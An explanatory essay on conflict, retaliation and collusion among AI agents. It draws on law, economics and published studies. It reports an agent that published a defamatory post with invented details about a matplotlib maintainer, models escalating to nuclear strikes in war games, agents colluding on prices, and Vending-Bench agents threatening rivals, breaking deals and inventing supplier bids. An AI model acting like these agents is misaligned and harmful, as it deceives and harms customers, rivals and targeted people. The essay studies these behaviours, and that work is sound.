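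No model completed a program in the study's first task, so the results can't show how many more programs the models would have finished without the waiting. Kumar and colleagues say they have not established whether the agents' arrangements made the whole group better or worse off. The set-up also had no outsiders, whereas on a real shared machine other people's jobs would be waiting too. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work describing agents that kept a shared resource locked for too long, or shut down another job to free one.

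### Signs that a bidding war has become harmful

An agent in a contest can't see everyone's gains and losses, but its own log contains useful evidence. If losers use up hours, fuel or computing that no seller receives, the contest wastes resources. If the total value of what the rivals use up this way exceeds what the prize is worth to any of them, they would all do better to draw lots.

An agent can easily count how many attempts each success takes. A bidder in an auction needs a few bids to win a slot, and one that needs hundreds of requests is probably competing by volume. A short pause is also an easy way to check for effects on outsiders. If a website slows down or a queue gets longer when the agent starts, and recovers when it pauses, the contest is hurting outsiders.

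The agent's stated reasons for bidding also matter. "We have already spent $90" justifies another bid only in something like a dollar auction, which the agent should not have entered.

A bid that the agent hopes to lose is harder to judge. When Alder pushes Birch up to $79 and then drops out, whether the move is a pure transfer depends on why Alder stopped well below what the slot was worth to it. If Alder wanted to use up Birch's cash and be left as the only haulier at the port, shippers will pay more later, and the agent should count that loss now.

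### Remedies other than refusing to bid

The simplest remedy is a spending cap that the principal sets before the first bid. It should cover everything the agent spends on the contest, including money it has already lost, because a cap on each bid would not end a dollar auction. The principal should also cap the agent's use of anything outsiders need, such as a crawler's requests per second or the number of slots a booking agent holds without a truck.

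A spending cap may cost the principal little. In Tullock's contest with two rivals and a prize worth 100, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If Alder alone caps its spending at 10 and Birch knows it, Birch's best reply is to spend about 21.6. Alder then wins 32 percent of the time and expects a profit of 21.6, so the cap costs it 3.4, while total spending falls from 50 to 31.6. If both firms cap at 10, each expects a profit of 40. But Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in 1998 that a cap on lobbying can increase total spending when one rival values the prize more than the other, because it gives the weaker rival a reason to keep competing.

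Sealed bids stop a different kind of escalation. Each firm submits one bid in secret, so neither can respond to the other, and the bids can't climb step by step as they do in a dollar auction. If the winner pays its own bid, a losing bid also has no effect on the price, so Alder can't run the price up for Birch and then drop out. But sealing the bids doesn't prevent waste if the losers still have to pay. The all-pay contest described earlier uses sealed bids, and the rivals together still spend the whole value of the prize on average.

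Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed batch auctions to address races for speed. Exchanges would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at a single price. A lead of a few millionths of a second would rarely matter, so firms would have to compete by offering better prices, which benefits the people they trade with. An agent can't introduce batch auctions on its own, but its principal can choose a market that uses them or ask the operator to adopt them.

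The single price is essential because batching alone doesn't stop bots from fighting over order. Ethereum processed transactions in batches, one block at a time, but the order within a block still affected who made the profit. Flashbots wants to let bots see pending transactions under strict controls and bid openly for a place behind them. Payments would then again replace most of the wasted computing. Flashbots acknowledges that such an auction takes time, which limits how short a network's blocks can be.

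## Judging retaliation

Spending caps and sealed bids limit a contest in which nobody has yet done anything wrong. Suppose Birch has cheated. Alder holds the morning slot, and Birch's agent has filled the afternoon with decoy bookings so that Alder can't return its empty container. Alder's agent must decide whether and how to retaliate.

An agent can retaliate to stop an ongoing wrong, to deter the next one, or to punish. One act may serve several purposes, but how far the response should go depends on the purpose. If Alder only wants to stop the decoys, it should do no more than it takes to get Birch to cancel them, and it should stop once Birch does. If it wants to deter Birch, the right size of response depends on what Birch would gain by cheating again and how likely Alder is to catch it. Punishment is meant to make Birch suffer for what it did, so Alder could punish Birch even when doing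 so changes nothing, and the punishment has no obvious limit.

Whatever the purpose of the retaliation, the agent should ask who will bear the loss, whether the loss is in proportion to the wrong, and whether anyone can undo it if the agent is mistaken. The table shows who would bear the loss from each of four possible responses and whether it could be undone.

| Alder's response | Purpose it can serve | Who bears the loss | Can Alder undo it? |
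|---|---|---|---|
| Report the decoys to the terminal, which cancels them | Stopping | Birch | Mostly, by correcting the report |
| Refuse to share dock windows with Birch for a month | Deterring | Birch, and Alder to some extent | Yes, by sharing again |
| Book decoys against Birch next week | Deterring or punishing | Birch and the small shippers | No, once the ship has sailed |
| Publish an angry post about Birch's dispatcher | Punishing | The dispatcher | No, because copies remain |

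Refusing to share is just hard bargaining, and Alder may do it even if Birch has done nothing wrong. A price cut aimed at Birch would also be retaliation, but shippers would gain from it. The decoys are the worst choice because they again cost ten shippers $150.

An agent has little reason to inflict punishment for its own sake. It is judging a dispute that involves its principal, usually with only part of the evidence. Once Birch has stopped cheating and has good reason not to start again, making Birch suffer more does not benefit Alder. Alder's owner may still want revenge, but a person should make that decision and be accountable for it.

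### The matplotlib case

The angry post has a real counterpart. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs with about 130 million downloads a month. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on his blog The Shamblog, that the project was struggling with a surge of poor code written with AI tools, so its maintainers required any contribution of new code to involve a human who understood the changes.

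In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI agent act on a person's computer and across the internet with little oversight. Shambaugh closed the request because of the policy and, as he explained in a follow-up post, because he had set the task aside for new programmers. He had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself, so that a beginner could learn from it.

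The agent answered with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. Willison (2026) also reported this in *12th February 2026*. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed that he had rejected the code because he felt insecure and threatened by a machine that could do his work. The agent had gone through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed what it had learned from the dispute, including "Fight back".

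The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The request, the attack and the apology came within a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. In the meantime, the maintainers discussed the speed-up further and decided it was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anybody.

By then the post had readers, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

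After six days the agent's operator came forward anonymously, and a later post on The Shamblog reproduces the operator's account. The operator described the agent as a social experiment. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and when it asked about a comment, the operator usually told it to respond by itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. However, the account also includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which contradicts the rest unless a "not" is missing. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator's only advice was to act more professionally.

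Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the only public activity logs cover what the agent did on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI. The long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and their style differed sharply from the operator's, which supports the first explanation. But the operator could have messaged the agent throughout the 59 hours, and may have invented the whole account.

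The agent's personality came from a text file that the agent could edit. The file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The operator didn't know when the last instruction appeared, so the agent may have added it. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to get past a model's safety training.

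The file did contain a kind of harm-avoidance rule: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." It failed partly because the agent could treat its attack as a fair reply to an injustice. In its post, the agent called the closing of its request discrimination, and somebody who fights discrimination isn't obviously being an asshole.

Shambaugh controlled access to something the agent wanted, so his position was more like the terminal's than a rival's, since he wasn't competing for anything. But he was one of the two sides in the dispute, so he wasn't an outsider either. A rule that protected only outsiders would have covered the readers whom the post misled, and perhaps the beginners whose task the dispute was about, but it wouldn't have covered Shambaugh, whom the agent attacked.

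To prevent the attack, a rule would have had to state that a refusal is not a wrong. The maintainers owed the agent nothing, and Shambaugh had applied an existing policy, so the agent had no wrong to stop, deter or punish. The safest condition for retaliation is that the other side has broken an obligation that a third party can check, which is the condition that already applies to threats.

The rule would also have needed to cover publishing claims about a named person. A ban on all criticism would go too far, because an agent might have good grounds to say that a policy is unfair. This agent could have argued that on the project's discussion page without investigating Shambaugh's motives. A sensible minimum for a post about an individual is that the agent can support every factual claim and a human approves the text before it is published. The operator's advice to be more professional would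 not have helped much, since a polite post with the same invented details would have been just as false and perhaps more convincing.

### Whom the law allows a party to hit

International law has detailed rules on who may suffer for a wrong, because states have no police to call. A wronged state may take *countermeasures*, which means breaking an obligation it owes the offender in order to make the offender comply. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 53 of its rules on state responsibility. Countermeasures may not involve force. The rules don't cover unfriendly but lawful acts, such as withdrawing voluntary aid.

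Under Article 49, an injured state may act only against the state responsible, and only to get it to stop the wrong and repair the damage. The commission's commentary describes this as inducement and expressly rules out punishment. If several measures would work, the injured state should pick one that lets it resume its obligations afterwards. Under Article 50, it may not breach certain obligations at all, including those that protect fundamental human rights. Before acting, it must demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It must suspend its measures if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can decide it, and end them once the other state complies.

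Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights were at stake. The two need not match exactly. When France refused to let American airlines change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the west coast of the United States, the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles altogether, and arbitrators found this proportionate. Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary breached a treaty between them over works on the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate, although it was aimed at the state that had broken the treaty.

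The rule about mistakes is especially useful for agents. A state that takes countermeasures because it wrongly believes another state has broken the law is responsible for its own breach, even if the belief was sincere. If Alder's agent mistakes a series of genuine bookings for decoys and retaliates, Alder should therefore pay for the harm, which gives it a reason to check first.

The UN General Assembly took note of these articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams 2002), but they are not a treaty. They also allow a good deal of harm to outsiders. If a state suspends a trade agreement, companies may go bankrupt, and according to the commentary such indirect effects "cannot be entirely avoided". Outsiders can object only if the state taking the measure also owed them something. The articles would therefore do little to protect a small shipper to whom Alder has promised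 nothing.

American labour law draws a similar line in disputes between unions and employers. A union may strike against or picket the employer it has a dispute with, called the *primary* employer. Section 8(b)(4) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids the union to coerce a neutral employer into cutting off business with the primary one, a tactic known as a secondary boycott. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, explains the details in *Secondary boycotts (Section 8(b)(4))*. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Woodwork Manufacturers v. NLRB* that the section applies to pressure on neutral employers and not to the primary dispute.

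Labor law allows a union to persuade a neutral firm but not to coerce it. The union may ask the firm's manager to stop dealing with the primary employer, or hand leaflets to the firm's customers. The NLRB also dismissed a complaint about a banner and a giant inflatable rat that a union had displayed near a neutral employer's entrance. But a union may not picket a neutral firm to force it to stop dealing with the primary employer, or encourage the firm's workers to strike for that purpose. An agent in a dispute could follow the same rule. Alder's agent may send Birch's fuel supplier an accurate account of the decoy bookings, but it may not flood the supplier's ordering system with requests until it drops Birch.

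Trucking companies are a harder case because their trucks stop at other firms' loading docks. Since 1950 the NLRB has presumed that picketing at such a dock is lawful if the pickets are there only while the truck is there and the truck's owner is doing normal business, stay reasonably close to the truck, and make clear which company they have a dispute with. The aim is to minimize the impact on neutrals without making the pressure on the primary employer useless.

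The law treats a neutral firm as the primary employer's ally, and stops protecting it, if it takes over work that the employer would have done itself if not for the strike. By the same reasoning, a firm that lends Birch its booking account for the decoys has joined the dispute and is no longer an outsider. Merely selling Birch diesel doesn't make a firm part of the dispute.

Both bodies of law judge pressure mainly by its target, so they allow more incidental damage than the table of gains and losses would. When another company's drivers refuse to cross a picket line at the primary employer's plant, their company loses business, but the picketing is still lawful. This makes sense for strikes, which would otherwise be almost impossible. But an agent that controls hundreds of bookings can do much more incidental damage in an afternoon, so it should count the losses to outsiders as well as check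 its target.

### How feuds grow

A proportionate response can still do great damage if it provokes another. Suppose the first blow costs its victim $100. Each side answers a blow with probability *p*, and each answer does *r* times the damage of the blow before it. The expected damage from the whole exchange is

100 × (1 + *pr* + (*pr*)² + ...) = 100 / (1 − *pr*)

as long as *pr* is less than 1. If each side answers nine times in ten and does equal damage, the total is $1,000. If each answer does 20 percent less damage than the blow before, it falls to about $357. But if each does 20 percent more, *pr* is 1.08 and the expected total has no limit.

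A small bias can make that difference. If each side overestimates its own loss by 20 percent and tries to match it exactly, the damage grows with every round. An agent that always retaliates has a *p* of 1, so the exchange would never end even if each response exactly matched the injury. A rule that limits each response to half of the injury would hold the total damage to $200, even if both sides always retaliated.

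Economists study such feuds with *public-good games*. In a typical version, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group receives 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Players may then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. If they spend 3 tokens to fine a free rider 9, the group loses 12. The group recovers that loss if the free rider contributes all 20 of his tokens in the next round, because the extra contribution brings it a net gain of 12. If he pays to punish them back on the same scale, the group loses another 12.

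Many experiments rule out that last possibility by allowing only one stage of punishment. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let the players' actions determine the number of stages, with very few restrictions on who could punish whom and when. The players recognised the danger of feuds and chose strategies that prevented them.

Results were worse in a longer follow-up. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran the game for 30 periods, which earlier evidence suggested was long enough for the benefits of punishment to outweigh its costs. Players with a wide choice of punishments cooperated about as much as players with the standard kind. But their groups' earnings did not rise over time compared with those of groups that couldn't punish, because some individuals feuded and spending on punishment showed no sign of falling. Even if most people are sensible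 about retaliation, a few who aren't can use up the gains from cooperation.

### Language models in war games

Language models are probably less careful than those players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early test by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models facing a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

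Payne's own simulations are newer and let a conflict develop over many turns. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

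At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

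The threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and after 18 percent of those that used tactical weapons. More often, they escalated in return.

Payne also built in accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. Two of the three all-out wars happened because an accident escalated a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. An agent that retaliates against whatever it sees will retaliate against accidents too. In a port, a booking system that submits the same request twice could look like the start of hoarding. Asking Birch about it before responding takes a few seconds.

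But the design made escalation attractive. The side that took the more severe action gained territory at the other's expense, in proportion to the gap in severity, so conceding meant losing territory. A side won by gaining enough territory, whatever happened to civilians. The models also played leaders with written personalities, one of them a risk-taker who had staked his reputation on challenging a rival power, and in some scenarios a player read that its opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and newer models have since replaced all three, as he expected. His results show that these models would escalate when the rules rewarded it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an agent would do so in a commercial dispute where both sides can gain from a deal.

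### Whether restraint invites attack

A serious objection to limits on retaliation is that if rivals know an agent will never hit back, they may escalate against it, and its principal will soon switch it off. One of Payne's results supports this objection. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then kept to it. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of those games against other models.

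The objection is a good reason not to forbid all retaliation, but it doesn't justify hitting outsiders. Birch's agent decides whether to cheat by looking at what Birch stands to lose. If Alder's response also costs ten shippers $150, that adds nothing to Birch's loss. Retaliation aimed only at the offender can therefore deter just as well, as long as the offender doesn't care about the outsiders. (If it does, hurting them can add pressure. A union gains leverage by picketing a neutral firm because the primary employer needs that firm's business.)

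Targeted penalties can also become rare once they work. Sigmund (2007) discusses an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which players played six rounds of a public-good game without punishment and then six with it. Average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because punishing is expensive. But once most players cooperate, there should be little left to punish, and ideally the threat alone is enough. An agent that announces how it will penalize decoy bookings, and follows through, may therefore not have to impose the penalty often.

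A penalty deters cheating only if its size multiplied by the chance of suffering it exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose decoys earn Birch $30 and cost Alder $20, and Alder has an even chance of detecting them. The penalty then has to be more than $60, three times Alder's loss. If Alder limits the penalty to $20, the expected penalty is only $10, and Birch will keep cheating.

Alder could ask the terminal to impose the penalty. The decoys also cost the ten shippers $150, so a penalty based on the whole injury could be as high as $170. That would deter Birch even if the terminal caught it only one time in five. Alder has a weak claim to collect on the shippers' behalf. In international law, the International Law Commission likewise calls countermeasures by states other than the injured one controversial. But the terminal can write the charge into terms that every trucker accepts when booking,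 and it has no stake in the dispute between Alder and Birch.

This doesn't help when nobody can identify the offender. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, leaving Shambaugh with nobody to hold responsible, and used models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. An agent may be tempted to retaliate against whoever it can reach, such as the software's provider or its other users, but this punishes people who did nothing and gives the offender no reason to stop. Rivals who deliberately shelter behind outsiders raise a related problem, which has to be addressed when choosing the moves the rule covers.

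Deterrence also weakens when the parties don't expect to meet again. Refusing to share dock windows for a month is no threat to a firm that is about to leave the port. Payne's deadline games show how quickly past restraint can stop predicting future restraint. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of them, and in one game it struck on turn 19, after its opponent had learned over 18 turns to expect restraint. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. A deposit that Birch pays the terminal before it books would still work on the last day, because Birch would lose the money even if the two firms never met again.

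## Checking whether restraint hurts outsiders

Limits on retaliation rest on the assumption that less fighting means less harm. When rival sellers fight by cutting prices, less fighting can mean more harm, because their customers get the money that the sellers lose.

Suppose Alder and Birch both haul pallets to the port for small shippers, which costs each firm $6 a pallet. In a *price war*, where each keeps cutting its price to win customers from the other, they end up charging $7, and the shippers send 100 pallets a week. Then both firms' agents follow a rule to de-escalate, and the price settles at $10. This restraint hurts the shippers, who are outsiders, because they now pay $3 more per pallet and send only 70 pallets a week.

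Owners who still send pallets pay $3 more for each, which transfers $210 in total to Alder and Birch. The other 30 pallets stay in the warehouse, although hauling each one was worth more to its owner than the $6 it costs. If each $1 increase in price reduces demand by ten pallets, hauling these 30 was worth an average of $8.50 per pallet to their owners. The owners lose an average of $1.50 per pallet and the hauliers lose $1, so the lost sales waste $75 in total.

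| Weekly change when the price war ends | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shippers who still send pallets | −210 |
| Shippers who stop sending them | −45 |
| Alder and Birch together | +180 |
| Total | −75 |

This would pass a test that considers only the two rivals, because their joint profit rises from $100 to $280. The price effects don't cancel here, because the two firms have enough market power to keep the price well above cost. An agent that assumes price effects always cancel would therefore miss the harm too.

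### How pricing programs keep prices high

At $10, each firm hauls 35 pallets and makes $140 a week. If Birch charged $9.99, it could take nearly all 70 pallets and make about $280. But if Alder responds by restarting the price war, Birch makes only $50 a week while it lasts. Birch gains $140 once and loses $90 in each week of the war, so a two-week war is enough to make the cut unprofitable. This can work without any communication between the firms. If both expect a price cut to restart the war, neither cuts, and the market looks peaceful.

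Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn this by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of what each earns in each situation. Two such programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and the punishment faded over several rounds. But these programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so some economists doubted that firms would use them.

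Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. It could not message its rival.

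Fish and colleagues ran this experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt just repeated that profit came first, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to much higher prices and to joint profits close to those of a monopoly. The paper's August 2026 revision reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

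The agents' notes explain part of this. Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", and let it set its next price. The agent chose substantially higher prices than it had without the sentence. This is a worrying result for anyone who writes harm-avoidance rules, because a developer who wanted to make an agent less aggressive might write almost the same sentence. (Fear of price wars is probably not the whole explanation. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one.)

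### Producing less and dividing the market

Sellers can also show restraint by producing less. In a *Cournot market*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies such a market and an auction for network capacity, using agents running on Gemini Pro. Agents told to consider only the current round competed. Agents that played over several rounds and knew that they could all gain tended to cooperate.

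The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print is for the auction. It tells the agent to signal with a low bid, match a low bid from its opponent, and punish a high one. The experiment shows that agents can follow such a plan, but it is weaker evidence that they would come up with one, because the prompt supplies much of the strategy.

Yao and colleagues call the cooperative result the best for "social welfare", but they add up only the agents' own payoffs. Suppose two identical sellers in their Cournot model make a profit per unit of 12 minus their combined output. If they compete, each produces 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit and earns 16. If they cooperate, each produces 3 units at a profit of 6 per unit and earns 18. Cooperation therefore raises welfare from 32 to 36 by this measure. But the customers' surplus, which in this model is half the square of total output, falls from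 32 to 18, so the total including customers falls from 64 to 54.

Rivals can also avoid a fight by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two agents that sold the same two products and could not communicate divided the market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to repeat the experiment and reports that each firm took over the product it could make more cheaply in all ten runs with unequal costs. This saves some production costs but leaves customers with one seller for each product. With the costs and demand in that experiment, the standard formulas give a price of about 63 if both firms compete for a product and 70 if only one sells it.

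### What breaks the calm

Language models that sell against each other do not always end up with high prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared different set-ups of the same kind of agent. In one, the agent read the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. In another, it read only a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and chose probabilities, which a program then used to draw each price.

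When two agents selling identical goods both used the first set-up, customers kept 15 percent of the surplus. When both used the second, customers kept 95 percent. Customers bought the same amount either way, so the difference was entirely a transfer between them and the sellers. In a market where high prices also made customers buy less, the first set-up lost 12.9 percent of the total surplus that competition would have produced. The second, with updates every 50 rounds, lost 0.8 percent.

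Much of the gap came from what the agents could see. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, as did replacing the full history with a summary. But hiding prices doesn't reliably keep them down. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that couldn't. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and it raised its prices too. The market price averaged 0.26 towards the end, compared with a competitive level of about 0.11 and a ceiling of 0.36.

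More sellers may reduce collusion, but the evidence conflicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that cared about future profits raised prices above the competitive level by 22 percent with two agents, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting coordination. But in a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents all charged the maximum price from round 74 onwards. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), which had five GPT-4 firms, the four largest consistently produced less than they would have under competition.

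Competition law in most countries bans competitors from agreeing on prices, but it usually allows each to watch the other and keep its own price high. A rule that only required agents to obey the law might therefore allow everything that happened in the silent markets, though prosecutors may still investigate. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a U.S. Justice Department official, who said "'The model did it' is not compliance" at an antitrust conference in 2026.

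### Price agreements between vending machines

Agents that can write to each other often agree on prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation in which an agent manages a vending-machine business for a year. The agent handles stock, prices and negotiations with suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents have machines at the same location and can email one another. A page of notes titled *Andon Labs* describes one test in which the agents were told in the prompt that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year and the others would be shut down. Because this pushed the agents strongly to win by any means, the results are much better evidence of what the models are willing to do under pressure than of what they usually do.

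Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that coordinating prices was "a business strategy", and raised its main drinks prices by about 34 percent. It frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. A rule about threats might flag those messages, but for the wrong reason, because customers lost money when the rivals gave in. They would have paid less if Opus 4.8 had carried out its threat.

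Claude Fable 5, which came out soon afterwards, colluded more readily. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. (If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten.) Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both other models in the Arena.

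Fable 5's reasoning matters more for a harm-avoidance rule. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An agent ordered to avoid conflict would find such an agreement even easier to justify.

An agent can also control a rival's prices by controlling its supplies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests by Andon Labs. According to a summary of the card by the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026), an earlier version of the model made a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer and threatened to cut off its supply to dictate pricing. Andon Labs also lists this tactic for Mythos Preview and the Opus models before 4.8. Andon Labs did not have access to the final version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic expected to behave at least somewhat better.

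Andon Labs did not find this behavior in Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent in the same way. Claude Opus 5, a later model, offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that cites TechCrunch. A threat to cut off a dependent rival is a destructive threat if it breaks an obligation, so a rule against such threats could cover it. The discount involves no threat, and the rival may be glad to accept it, but customers at both machines pay more if the required retail price is high.

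The same test, run with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, also showed that these agreements can be unstable. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by software developer Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182, though TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented supplier bids.

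Sol deceived its rivals, but undercutting them didn't hurt customers, and a bigger price cut would have helped customers more. An evaluator who counts every broken promise as misconduct would therefore give the best marks to an agent that faithfully keeps a price-fixing agreement it should not have made.

All of this happened in simulations, and the models often identified them as such. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer on the grounds that customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It may behave better with real customers, but a company that lets it set prices would be relying on it to distinguish them from simulated ones.

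### When low prices lead to a monopoly

Sometimes a price war does hurt customers in the end. In *predatory pricing*, a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up, then charges monopoly prices. Suppose Alder cuts its price from $7 to $4 a pallet, while its costs stay at $6, and hauls all 130 pallets that shippers now want to send each week. It loses $260 a week, and Birch, which can't afford to match the price, closes after four weeks. Alder then raises its price to $11, hauls 60 pallets a week and makes $300 a week.

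Compared with the $7 price, shippers gain $345 in each cheap week and lose $320 in each monopoly week. Alder would have made $50 a week at $7, so the cheap weeks cost it $1,240 in total, and the monopoly earns it an extra $250 a week. By the end of the monopoly's fifth week, Alder has recovered that $1,240 and the shippers are worse off than if it had never cut its price. But if a new haulier arrives in the third week and brings the price back to $7, Alder has lost money overall and the shippers are better off.

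In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that proving predatory pricing requires showing that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the firm was likely to recover its losses later through higher prices. The second condition protects price cuts that simply benefit customers, even if they are a mistake for the firm.

Both conditions are hard to apply. Alder's $6 may include a share of its truck payments, which it owes whether or not the trucks carry anything. If fuel and the driver's time come to $3 a pallet, then $4 covers the extra cost of each trip. Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed in 1975 that courts should generally compare prices with variable costs like these, but the Supreme Court did not settle which measure to use. The European Court of Justice presumes that a dominant firm's prices are predatory if they are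 below average variable cost. It can also condemn higher prices that still don't cover total cost, if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

To judge whether a firm will recover its losses, a regulator has to forecast who might enter the market and how quickly. European law does not require proof of recovery, which makes predators easier to catch but also makes it riskier for a dominant firm to charge low prices. Winning most of a market with low prices is weak evidence of predation. When Bichler and colleagues tested their second set-up against older learning programs, the language model earned 71 to 72 percent of the industry's profit, mainly by undercutting those programs. Its prices were still above its costs, and customers kept 72 to 84 percent of the surplus.

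AI agents may also weaken one of the assumptions behind the *Brooke Group* decision. The cigarette maker Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson had sold generic cigarettes at a loss to punish it for its low prices and force it to raise them. The Court thought cigarette makers were unlikely to recover such losses by keeping prices high together without an express agreement. That assumption seems less safe for sellers that use language models, since the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment kept prices high without exchanging messages. An agent could start a price war to discipline a rival and recover its losses without driving anyone out of business.

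### Who benefits from the calm?

Before a developer tells agents to de-escalate, it should work out who would benefit, which depends on what the rivals would stop doing.

| What both agents stop doing | Who benefits from the calm |
|---|---|
| Undercutting each other at prices above cost | Alder and Birch, at the shippers' expense |
| Blocking the terminal gate | Both firms and the drivers stuck behind them |
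| Making decoy bookings | The shippers who need the slots |
| Selling below cost to drive the other out | The weaker firm now, and shippers later if a monopoly was likely |

The developer should assume that both sides will follow the rule, because many firms may use the same model. If only Alder's agent refuses to cut prices, Birch can still cut its own and win customers. But if both firms' agents follow a rule against starting price wars, the developer would in effect have set a price floor, coordinating the firms' prices without any agreement between them.

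After the agents stand down, the clearest warning sign is a price that rises although costs haven't changed. A drop in sales confirms that some value has been lost. Steady sales don't prove that customers are unharmed, because customers may have no alternative. Average prices can also hide how the sellers behave, so Bichler and colleagues recommend that regulators look at individual transaction prices over time.

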